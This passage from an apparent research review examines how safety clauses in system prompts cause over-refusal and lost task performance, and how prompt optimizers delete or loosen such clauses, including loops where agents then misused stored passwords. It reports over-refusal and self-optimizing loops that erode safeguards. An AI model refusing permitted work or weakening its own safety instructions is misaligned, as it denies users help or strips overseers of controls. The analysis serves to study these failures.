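If the outcomes of two models vary independently, the variance of the difference between their performance drops is the sum of the two variances, so comparing the drops takes about twice as many tasks per model as measuring one. With 20% discordant tasks, detecting a 5-point drop in one model takes about 620 tasks, while detecting a 5-point difference between two models' drops takes about 1,250 tasks for each model, compared with the 56 tasks in LPS-Bench.

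## How do wording and specificity change the cost?

A developer who must use a particular model can still rewrite the safety clause. The clause can be vague or specific, short or long, and included in every prompt or only when a request calls for it. It can just forbid something, or also tell the model what to offer instead. The effects of these features are hard to separate because more specific clauses are usually longer, and most experiments change several features at once.

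### Vague and specific wording

Gupta and Tanwisuth found that clearer system prompts made models refuse more. They wrote eight kinds of prompt, with aims such as refusing, answering directly or asking for clarification, and gave each kind three levels of clarity. The table shows an example of each level and the averages over 13 models. The last two columns are refusal rates calculated from the average d′ and c.

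| Level of clarity | Example | d′ | c | Unsafe requests refused | Safe requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | "prioritize safety" | 2.36 | 0.51 | 75% | 4.6% |
| Explicit | "if the user's request could enable physical harm, decline to answer" | 2.35 | 0.44 | 77% | 5.4% |
| Explicit, with a default | "if you are unsure whether a request is safe, refuse by default" | 2.41 | 0.36 | 80% | 5.8% |

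Twelve of the 13 models refused more readily under the explicit prompts than under the vague ones. The models' ability to tell safe requests from unsafe ones, measured by d′, changed no more than expected by chance.

An explicit clause can still be broad. Many harmless requests "could enable physical harm", including questions about kitchen knives and bleach, and a default of refusing when in doubt applies to borderline requests like these. Gupta and Tanwisuth did not test whether a narrower prohibition causes fewer refusals. Their averages also include prompts that encourage answering, so the effect in the refusal conditions alone may differ. Similarly, in secure coding, reminders that named exact vulnerabilities led to more broken programs than generic reminders did.

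How a prompt ranks safety against helpfulness also affects refusals. *Please refuse to answer me!* compared one-line prompts that ranked helpfulness above, equal to or below safety, and found that changing only the ranking changed the refusal rate substantially. A phrase such as "safety comes first" may therefore add refusals even when the rest of the clause is narrow, although nobody seems to have tested that combination.

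### Short and long prompts

An experiment for a Harvard course on AI alignment compared three styles of safety system prompt:

- The minimal prompt asked the model in a few sentences to be helpful, honest and harmless, to refuse unsafe requests briefly and to offer safer alternatives.
- The principles prompt listed eight general values, such as respect for privacy.
- The rules prompt had about thirty lines of detailed instructions.

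The study tested eight versions, covering every combination of the three plus no prompt. It tested each version on 500 questions (200 borderline requests, 200 harmful ones and 100 exam questions from MMLU-Pro) and ran each test three times with new samples.

On DeepSeek-R1-Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model with little safety training, the minimal prompt raised over-refusal of borderline requests most, and combinations that included it tended to score worse than those without it. But the minimal prompt also gave the highest MMLU-Pro accuracy on both this model and RealSafe-R1-8B, which had extra safety training.

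The minimal prompt doesn't specify what counts as unsafe, so the model has to work it out, which could explain the added refusals. The accuracy result may have come from the prompt's instruction to be concise. The experiment capped the length of each response, and DeepSeek often ran out of tokens before reaching an answer, so the instruction may have helped it finish in time. The rules prompt also included an instruction to be brief, but it was one line among thirty.

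The prompt style that led to the fewest refusals of the hardest borderline requests also depended on the model. It was the principles prompt for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the rules prompt for Gemini 2.5 Flash. These rankings could easily be noise, because each run included only 50 of the hardest questions. At a refusal rate of 30%, the standard error is about 6.5 percentage points for one run and 3.7 for three. The prompts differed in content as well as style. For example, the principles prompt told the model to ask when a user's intent was unclear, and the minimal prompt did not.

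In *Mitigating the Safety-Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) varied the amount of safety text more systematically, testing three Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. The short version of the safety text was one sentence saying that the model cannot answer questions that violate regulations. The long version also listed the titles of 21 categories of forbidden content, such as violence and invasion of privacy.

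Averaged over the three models, the single sentence raised the share of safe responses to harmful requests from 69% to 84% and refusals of harmless requests from 5.7% to 13.2%. If every safe response to a harmful request counts as a refusal, d′ was about 2.1 with and without the sentence. On that assumption, the sentence made the models more likely to refuse in general, but no better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones.

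The size of the loss depended heavily on the test. On XSTest, the 8-billion-parameter model refused 12 of the 250 safe questions with the sentence and 8 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless requests chosen because models tend to refuse them, the sentence raised its refusal rate from 15% to 41%.

The long list made the models safer but caused more over-refusal than the single sentence. Wang and colleagues found that the models often matched a harmless request to a listed category that did not apply. A list of forbidden subjects seems to give a model more ways to misclassify a request. The single sentence was also vaguer, so length alone may not explain the difference.

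### A robot that fails more often without becoming much safer

The largest loss from a longer safety prompt appears in a robotics study, *SafeManip* (Huang, Huynh and colleagues, 2026), which tested models that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Simulated robots did kitchen tasks, and a monitor checked each attempt for eight categories of violation, such as collisions, unstable grips and contamination of clean dishes.

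In a side experiment, Huang and colleagues added safety text to the instructions of one model, a version of NVIDIA's GR00T N1.5. In the short text, they told the robot that safety mattered more than success and that it should move slowly and stop if uncertain. In the long text, they explained each of the eight categories. All results are percentages of attempts. The last column is the violation rate minus the success rate, which is the smallest possible share of attempts that both failed and broke a rule.

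| Instruction | Added words | Succeeded | Broke at least one rule | Failed and broke a rule, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 0 | 43.9 | 71.8 | 27.9 |
| Short safety text | About 100 | 26.4 | 69.4 | 43.0 |
| Long safety text | Over 400 | 6.9 | 65.1 | 58.2 |

The short text lowered success by 17.5 points and violations by only 2.4 points. If each instruction was tested with the benchmark's usual 2,500 attempts (50 on each of 50 tasks), the standard error of each difference would be about 1.3 points. The drop in success would then be far larger than chance could explain, while the drop in violations would be just under two standard errors.

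Some loss of success was intended, since the robot was instructed to stop when it could not finish safely. If it had obeyed, most of its failures would have broken no rules. But with the long text, at least 58% of attempts both failed and broke a rule, so the loss seems to reflect an inability to do the task more than caution.

Unfamiliar text alone could therefore explain much of the result. A robot model learns from demonstrations paired with task instructions, and several hundred words of safety advice may resemble nothing in its training. Huang and colleagues warn that the effect may depend strongly on how the prompt interacts with the training data. The experiment did not include a placebo clause, which would have settled the question. If 400 words about the history of the kitchen had also brought success down to 7%, the safety content would not have been the cause.

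Even the small drop in violations may not reflect safer behavior. Huang and colleagues point out that a robot that stalls early faces fewer situations where it could break a rule. They correct for this in their main results by dividing violations by the number of such situations, but they don't correct the figures for the safety texts.

These results don't carry over easily to chat models, which train on long and varied instructions. They matter mainly for specialized models trained on a narrow range of text.

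### Reminders added only when a request needs them

A clause that appears in every prompt affects every request, including the many that have nothing to do with it. Sentinel, a method that *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* introduced in 2026, chooses a reminder separately for each request. It works in five steps:

1. The model reads the request, and the program records its activations before the model writes anything.
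2. The program computes two kinds of score. One measures how far the activations resemble those for harmful requests, and the other how far they favor opening words such as "sorry" over words such as "sure".
3. A classifier uses the scores to predict what would happen without a reminder: the model complies with a harmful request, refuses a harmful one, refuses a harmless one or answers a harmless one.
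4. If the classifier predicts harmful compliance, the program usually adds a safety reminder after the request. If it predicts a mistaken refusal, the program usually adds a reminder to be helpful. It can also add both reminders or neither.
5. The model writes its answer.

The researchers tested Sentinel on eight open-weight models with 7 to 31 billion parameters. They scored the classifier on requests that were not in its training data. The table compares Sentinel with adding reminders to every request. All figures are percentages.

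| Reminder | Jailbreaks that succeeded | Ordinary requests refused | Previously refused harmless requests refused again |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.0 | 0.0 | 88.7 |
| Safety, every time | 30.5 | 2.9 | 85.2 |
| Helpfulness, every time | 68.2 | 0.0 | 60.0 |
| Both, every time | 45.7 | 0.1 | 76.7 |
| Chosen by Sentinel | 35.2 | 0.1 | 55.7 |

Sentinel stopped nearly as many jailbreaks as the constant safety reminder and caused about as few mistaken refusals as the constant helpfulness reminder, a combination no fixed reminder achieved.

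The last column contains only harmless requests that the model had already refused, so, as with Self-Reminder, it can't show new refusals. The column for ordinary requests is a better measure of the safety reminder's downside. It covers 751 requests that the models had answered before, and the reminder made them refuse about 20.

The helpfulness reminder cut the jailbreak success rate from 96% to 68%, although it was meant to encourage answers. Perhaps any sentence placed after a disguised request weakens the disguise. If so, part of the safety reminder's benefit comes from its position. Testing a placebo clause in the same place would show how large that part is.

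Sentinel also has practical limits. It requires the model's activations, which vendors of closed models don't normally provide, and a separate classifier for each model, trained on labeled examples.

An older method, *PrimeGuard* (Manczak, Zemour and colleagues, 2024), uses a second copy of the same model as a guard instead of using activations. The guard processes the request together with the full 15-rule safety policy and classifies it as no violation, a possible violation or a direct violation. It also writes a short tip for handling the request. When there is no violation or a direct one, the main copy receives only its ordinary instructions and the tip, not the policy. The tip encourages either a helpful answer or a polite refusal. The guard re-evaluates possible violations and answers them itself.

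The table compares having no policy, putting the policy in the system prompt, and routing requests through the guard. A language model rated helpfulness from 1 to 5 on 200 ordinary requests. False refusals are shown as the percentage of safe XSTest questions each model declined.

| Model | Helpfulness | False refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x22B | 4.17 → 4.14 → 4.29 | 0.8 → 0.8 → 0.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 3.99 → 3.93 → 4.01 | 0.0 → 7.2 → 10.4 |
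| Phi-3-mini | 3.88 → 3.94 → 3.74 | 12.0 → 12.0 → 20.0 |

Routing made all three models much safer, with safe responses to 97% to 98% of unsafe requests. But it reduced false refusals only for the largest model and increased them for the other two. When the guard misclassifies a request, the error carries over to the answer. With 200 requests, most differences in helpfulness are too small to distinguish from noise. The routing prompts also contained worked examples of good answers, which could have raised the scores on their own.

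When Manczak and colleagues replaced the guard's tailored tips with the fixed sentence "Answer in a helpful way", Mistral 7B's false refusals rose from 13 to 22. This suggests that guidance works better when it fits the request, but a difference of nine questions on one model is weak evidence.

Wang and colleagues gave Qwen3 models the option of looking up a document of 107 safety rules. Without special training, the models refused 25% of harmless requests on average, compared with 13% under the one-sentence reminder, and refused 77% of OR-Bench-Hard. They distinguished harmful from harmless requests slightly better, with a d′ of about 2.4 instead of 2.1, but had a much stronger tendency to refuse. Further training reduced average refusals of harmless requests to about 5% while keeping nearly 99% of responses to harmful requests safe. The harmless requests in that training came from the same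 source as OR-Bench-Hard, so the improvement may be smaller on requests from other sources.

Adding rules only when needed therefore reduces the performance loss if the judge that decides when to add them is capable or specially trained. A weak judge can increase the loss.

### Refusing and offering something else

A refusal instruction can cover only when to decline, or it can also specify what help the model may still give. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes how OpenAI moved from the first approach to the second in its training policy. Under the old policy, a model refused outright if a request came too close to asking for advice on wrongdoing. Under the new one, it may give a high-level summary or general good practice, as long as the answer doesn't meaningfully help someone do harm. It still refuses, politely, if the user states a harmful purpose.

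Instructions in a prompt can shift replies slightly toward the kind they ask for, but most replies stay the same. One of Gupta and Tanwisuth's eight kinds of prompt told models to provide safe alternatives when direct help would be unsafe, and it raised the share of such replies from 2.8% to 6.8%. Prompts that told models to refuse raised outright refusals from 15.5% to 20.8%.

*PsychoSafe* has the most elaborate wording of this kind. Its system prompt covers five subjects, including suicide, drugs and violence, and requires four parts in each refusal: a warm acknowledgment with a gentle refusal, a step the person can take alone, a professional service to contact, and a hopeful closing. The 28% gain in the quality of refusals is a rise from 72 to 92 on a 100-point scale. Part of that gain is almost automatic, because referrals to outside help raise the score and the prompt requires them.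 The replies also became more relevant to the user's situation, which adding a fixed formula could not achieve.

The alternative did not prevent over-refusal. Refusals of XSTest's safe questions almost doubled, even though the prompt told the model to treat educational questions as harmless and to judge intent from context. That figure includes partial refusals, so some of these replies may have contained a usable answer alongside the offer of support.

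The effect on ordinary tasks was mixed. Compared with a plain prompt, accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, rose from 84.5% to 85.1%. On HellaSwag, where a model picks the most plausible continuation of a short text, it fell from 62.1% to 57.1%. With standard errors of about half a point, the 5-point loss is not due to chance. But the prompt is long, and it was not compared with a placebo of equal length, so the loss may have little to do with its advice on refusals.

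The minimal prompt in the Harvard experiment also asked for safer alternatives, and it caused the most over-refusal in one model. Offering an alternative probably makes a refusal less of a problem for users, because they still get some help. There is no good evidence that offering alternatives makes mistaken refusals less common.

### A vague clause rewritten as a narrow one

Suppose a company that sells cleaning products runs a chat assistant with this clause in its system prompt:

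> Safety is the top priority. Do not discuss dangerous chemicals or anything that could cause harm. When in doubt, refuse.

A customer who has just poured bleach onto a floor washed with vinegar needs an answer at once, and the clause gives the assistant three reasons to withhold it. A narrower version might read:

> Do not give instructions for producing a toxic gas or an explosive. If a customer asks which products are unsafe to mix, name them, explain the danger and say what to do after an accident. Answer other cleaning questions normally.

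Both clauses are invented, and no experiment has compared this pair. The evidence for the separate changes varies a good deal.

| Change | Evidence that it reduces the cost |
|---|---|
| Remove "When in doubt, refuse" | Fairly good. Adding such a default made models readier to refuse in Gupta and Tanwisuth's experiment, and a similar instruction made Amazon Nova Pro refuse harmless biology work. |
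| Remove "Safety is the top priority" | Moderate. Prompts that rank safety first raise refusals, but the tests used whole prompts built around that ranking. |
| Tell the model to answer other questions normally | Mixed. The helpfulness reminder in the Sentinel experiment rescued many refused requests but stopped far fewer jailbreaks than the safety reminder, and the exception in *PsychoSafe* did not prevent a rise in over-refusal. |
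| Name the forbidden act instead of a subject | Plausible only. The explicit prompts that researchers tested were broad, and long lists of forbidden subjects made over-refusal worse. |
| Say what the model should offer | Plausible for over-refusal. There is better evidence that it improves the replies that do refuse. |

The narrow clause does not mention poisoning a person with a cleaning product, so the assistant would have to rely on its trained-in refusal for such a request. A fair comparison would therefore include harmful requests that only the vague clause covers, as well as ordinary and borderline questions. It would also add neutral text to the vague clause, because the narrow one is about twice as long.

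## Is the cost large enough for a prompt optimizer to remove the clause?

A prompt optimizer removes a safety clause only if it tries a version of the prompt without the clause and then keeps that version. Whether it tries one depends on how it writes new prompts. How much the clause lowers performance mainly affects whether the optimizer keeps the version without it.

### One round of optimization

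GEPA, a well-known prompt optimizer, repeats five steps, which Agrawal, Tan and colleagues describe in *GEPA* (2025):

1. The program picks a prompt from a pool that at first holds only the developer's original.
2. It runs that prompt on a few training tasks and records the answers, the scores and any feedback, such as error messages.
3. A language model reads the prompt and these records and writes a new version.
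4. The program runs the new version on the same few tasks and discards it unless the score rises.
5. It scores each surviving version on a larger validation set and adds it to the pool.

When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average validation score. MIPROv2, another common optimizer, first generates many candidate instructions and worked examples, then searches for the combination that scores best.

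The validation sets are fairly small. Agrawal and colleagues used 300 tasks for each of three benchmarks, and 45, 111 and about 120 for three others. They also ran MIPROv2 on the same benchmarks. *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?* (Han and Kim, 2026) used 150 validation tasks for GEPA, MIPROv2 and TextGrad. Commercial test sets can be even smaller. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes optimization loops for contract review, legal compliance and code quality that ran on sets of 9 to 100 cases.

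### The chance that the shorter prompt wins

Let d be the true cost of a clause and s the standard error of the paired comparison. The measured gain from deleting the clause varies around d, roughly along a bell curve with standard deviation s. The probability that the prompt without the clause scores higher is therefore about

Φ(d/s)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. With 20% discordant tasks, a set of 100 tasks and a cost of 2 percentage points, s is about 4.5 points, so d/s is 0.45 and the prompt without the clause wins about 67% of the time. The table gives this probability for other costs and set sizes, again with 20% discordant tasks.

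| Tasks in the set | No cost | 2-point cost | 5-point cost | 10-point cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 50% | 62% | 77% | 94% |
| 100 | 50% | 67% | 87% | 99% |
| 300 | 50% | 78% | 97% | Over 99% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 92% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

A prompt optimizer that compares prompts on 300 tasks would very likely remove a safety clause that lowers the score by 5 points, but a loss below 1 point would have little effect on its choice. The safety prompt in *STAR-S* lowered two models' average scores on ordinary tests by 0.24 and 0.77 points. If those losses are real, the prompt without the safety text would win 54% to 62% of such comparisons.

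The formula ignores ties, which are common on very small sets. If GEPA compares two prompts on four tasks in step 4, they tie about half the time, and GEPA keeps the new version only if it scores higher. Deleting a clause that has no effect on performance then passes about 26% of the time, compared with 29% for a clause that lowers performance by 2 points and 42% for one that lowers it by 10. Wahi's loops instead kept an edit if the pass rate on the training cases did not fall, so deleting a clause that affects none of the results always passes the score test, although Wahi's edits also had to pass other checks.

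A stricter optimizer could require a gain that is statistically significant at the 5% level. The chance that a deletion passes is then about Φ(d/s − 1.64). On 100 tasks, the optimizer would delete a clause that doesn't affect performance in at most about 5% of attempts, and one that lowers performance by 2 points in about 12%. But a larger task set makes the test more sensitive to small effects. On 1,000 tasks, the optimizer would delete the clause with the 2-point effect in about 41% of attempts.

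### Many candidates and repeated rounds

Suppose an optimizer writes four new versions of a prompt that are otherwise equally good, but only three include the safety clause. If the clause doesn't affect the expected score, the version without it has a 25% chance of scoring highest. On a 100-task test, that chance rises to about 44% if the clause lowers the expected score by 2 points, and to about 97% if it lowers it by 10 points. These figures assume that all four versions share half of the noise variance, which is roughly what Hu and Tang (2026) measured in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*.

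Luck also matters more when there are more candidates. Under the same assumptions, the best of four equally good versions scores about 3.3 points above their average, and the best of 16 about 5.6 points above it. Both leads are larger than the 2 points that deleting the clause would gain, so a version that keeps the clause can easily win by luck.

Hu and Tang had Qwen models rewrite their own instructions, and in some of these runs they tested every candidate on 600 separate questions. After the first rewrite, only 4% to 39% of new versions were real improvements. When the rewriting loop reused the same 16 questions to choose between versions, the final prompt scored 13 to 20 points higher on them than on the separate questions. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. A prompt that scores 5 points higher on a small validation set after losing its safety clause may therefore be no more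 accurate on other questions.

Reusing the same questions might also make the optimizer less likely to delete a clause later in the process. If the current prompt scored high partly by luck, the small gain from deleting a clause may not be enough to beat that score. Hu and Tang's results are consistent with this effect but do not isolate it.

Repeated rounds increase the risk that the optimizer deletes a harmless clause by chance. If it accepts a deletion whenever the shorter prompt scores higher on 100 new tasks, it will accept about 45% of the time even when the clause has no effect on performance. After five attempts, the clause has a 5% chance of remaining in the prompt. If the optimizer instead required a significant improvement at the 5% level, that chance would be at least 77%. A deletion is also hard to reverse, because the language model writes each new version from a prompt that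 no longer contains the clause.

### Rewriting and a preference for short prompts

Many optimizers rewrite a whole passage at once and score the rewrite as a whole. If a new version adds an instruction that raises the score by 8 points and drops a safety clause that has no effect on the score, the optimizer will probably keep the new version.

A clause can also disappear when an optimizer removes redundancy from the prompt. *SCOPE* (2025), an optimizer for agents, uses a language model to merge similar rules and find specific rules that a more general one already covers. A general rule about privacy could then replace a rule against giving out a patient's address. Limiting the number of edits per round does not prevent this because, as Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, many small edits can add up to a large change.

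In *Masked Erosion*, Liu and Long (2026) compared ways of asking a language model to improve an agent's instructions. An automatic judge counted the proposals that weakened or removed a safety check.

| What the model could do | Proposals that weakened a check |
|---|---|
| Only add tips | 0 of 40 |
| Rewrite the text | 8 of 50 |
| Merge and consolidate rules | 11 of 50 |
| Make the instructions cheaper to run | 12 of 50 |

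The counts are rough. The researchers checked three flagged proposals for each of the last three methods and confirmed one, two and three, respectively.

A length penalty in the optimizer's score applies to every clause. If the score subtracts 0.01 points per token, a 50-token clause carries a penalty of half a point in every run, so the optimizer will tend to remove the clause if it has no measurable benefit.

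But optimization can also make a prompt much longer. GEPA's prompts are up to 9.2 times shorter than MIPROv2's, which include worked examples, yet GEPA turned a one-sentence prompt into a page of instructions. *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026) tracked 54 runs in which six models revised system prompts, and three of the models tended to keep adding words.

### The mix of tasks and what the score rewards

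A safety clause can lower scores far more on borderline requests than on ordinary tasks, so whether an optimizer removes it depends on how many of each the test set contains. Given the losses *STAR-S* measured for Qwen3, the prompt without the safety text would outscore the prompt with it about 57% of the time on a set of 300 tasks if 2% of them resemble XSTest, and about 97% of the time if half of them do.

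The choice of score can reverse which prompt an optimizer favors, as it would for Claude Opus 4.5 with BaxBench's generic security reminder. If the two prompts gave different results on 10% of tasks, an optimizer that counted working programs would favor the prompt without the reminder about 83% of the time. An optimizer that counted only programs that were both working and secure would almost never favor that prompt.

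Some optimizers include safety in the goal. Agrawal and colleagues tested GEPA on a privacy task scored on both answer quality and how much personal information leaks to an outside model. GEPA raised GPT-4.1 mini's score from 78.6 to 94.5. *SafeEvolve* (2026) instructs a language model to strengthen the safety prompt while preserving completion of harmless tasks and avoiding "broad refusal". In these cases, a clause that prevents harm can raise the score, so the optimizer may keep it.

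A score that includes safety still covers only the dangers in the test set. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, found this problem in program code rather than prompts. Language models revised programs that check a user's permissions, mainly to make them more efficient. Some revised programs reused an earlier permission decision instead of checking again, and they passed every test. When the researchers changed the authorization rules, 22 of the 24 programs revised by GPT-5.6 Sol became unsafe, while the originals still worked correctly. An optimizer could similarly remove a safety clause from a prompt if no test task contains the situation the clause covers.

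### Experiments that tracked safety clauses

The most direct evidence comes from So and colleagues, who gave agents four written safeguards and let an optimization loop remove them. In most loops, a program proposed deleting one safeguard in each of eight rounds. The loop then compared the prompts with and without that safeguard on 40 tasks, about four of which contained a trap. Because each edit changed only one safeguard, the researchers could measure the gain from that deletion alone.

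In one setting, agents used apps such as Gmail and Venmo, and the safeguards told them not to log in with another user's password. No single deletion produced a gain clearly above chance. A prompt-optimization loop that required only a higher score accepted 48% of the proposed deletions, while one that required a significant gain accepted 4%. Five of the six loops with the simpler rule removed enough safeguards that the agent misused passwords in more than 5% of the tasks with traps. The deletions didn't improve performance on new ordinary tasks, where agents solved 35.8% with the final prompts and 40.0% with the original prompt.

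In the other setting, agents deleted old files in a simulated computer system. One safeguard was a confirmation rule, which told the agent to ask the owner before acting. The researchers controlled how much this rule reduced performance by making the owner stay silent on some tasks. The table shows how many of six loops lost their protection against harmful deletions under each acceptance rule. The last column counts proposals to delete the confirmation rule when it was the only effective safeguard left.

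| Cost in percentage points | Loops unprotected, higher score required | Loops unprotected, significant gain required | Deletions of the rule that passed the significance test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 11 |
| 3.3 | 4 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 11 |
| 8.3 | 5 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 1 of 7 |
| 15.0 | 3 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 8 |
| 31.7 | 5 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 4 of 4 |

With the simpler rule, loops lost their protection about as often at zero cost as at high cost, so a clause's disappearance is poor evidence that it was hurting performance. With the significance test, the loops deleted the confirmation rule mainly when its cost was large. At a cost of 15 points, all six loops stayed protected when each comparison used 20 tasks, but none did when it used 40.

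This is good evidence that an optimizer will delete a safety clause when doing so improves performance. But the performance penalties were artificial, and a program proposed the deletions, so these loops don't show how often a real optimizer would propose one.

So and colleagues also ran 18 loops in which a language model was told to make the text cheaper to run and could rewrite it freely. The model rarely deleted a safeguard but often loosened one, for instance by requiring an account check only when it was unclear who owned the account. The loops accepted ten edits to safety text, which raised success on new tasks by an average of 7.5 points. The seven edits that relaxed a check gained 8.2 points, and the other three gained 5.8. With so few edits, this difference is too small to attribute to the relaxed checks. Some edits also changed other parts of the login procedure.

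Unmodified optimizers have so far mostly left safety text in place. In three GEPA runs by So and colleagues, which scored only task success, every final prompt kept the password rules word for word. However, two of the prompts gained an instruction to log in with the stored passwords, which can weaken the rules' effect. The original model still behaved safely with these prompts, but a weaker model, Qwen3-30B, misused passwords in 2 of 40 runs with one and 5 of 40 with the other, compared with none of 80 with the original prompt.

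Han and Kim's prompts included an instruction to answer "UNANSWERABLE" when the text did not contain enough information. The optimizers' scoring gave no credit for following this instruction, since all the training and validation questions had answers. Even so, the key phrases of this and other unscored requirements remained in 61 of 63 cases. In one test, when the model had enough room to finish its answers, it abstained on 88% to 90% of the unanswerable questions under the optimized prompts, compared with 89% under the original prompt.

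The abstention instruction may still have lowered performance, even though the optimizers kept it. Each run tried only 1 to 10 different prompts, so the optimizers may never have tested a version without the instruction. Han and Kim also did not test the original prompt without it.

Wahi reports a case from commercial use in which an optimizer raised the score by removing tax rules from the prompt. The deletion helped only because a contract that lacked mandatory tax clauses had been mislabeled as compliant, so the model lost credit for correctly reporting the omission. Wahi doesn't report how large the gain was.

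### An experiment that would isolate the gain

No published experiment appears to have measured how much performance an unmodified prompt optimizer gains by deleting a refusal condition or a general caution. A suitable experiment would start from a realistic prompt with such a clause and run the optimizer many times, saving every version it tries. Whenever the optimizer keeps a version without the clause, the researchers would put the clause back, leave the rest of the new prompt unchanged, and score both versions on tasks not used in the optimization. The difference in scores would be the gain from the deletion alone.

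A second set of runs would start with a placebo clause instead of the safety clause. If the optimizer removes the placebo just as often, the likely cause is chance, rewriting or a preference for short prompts. Both sets should use several mixes of ordinary tasks and borderline requests, and the researchers should count weakened clauses as well as deleted ones. They should also test harmful requests separately to tell whether a deletion made the model less safe.

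Such an experiment would need about 42 optimization runs with each clause to distinguish a 60% rate of clause loss from a 30% rate with 80% power. *Masked Erosion* used three GEPA runs. Confirming a 2-point gain from deletion would also take about 3,900 new tasks if the outcomes with and without the clause differed on 20% of them.
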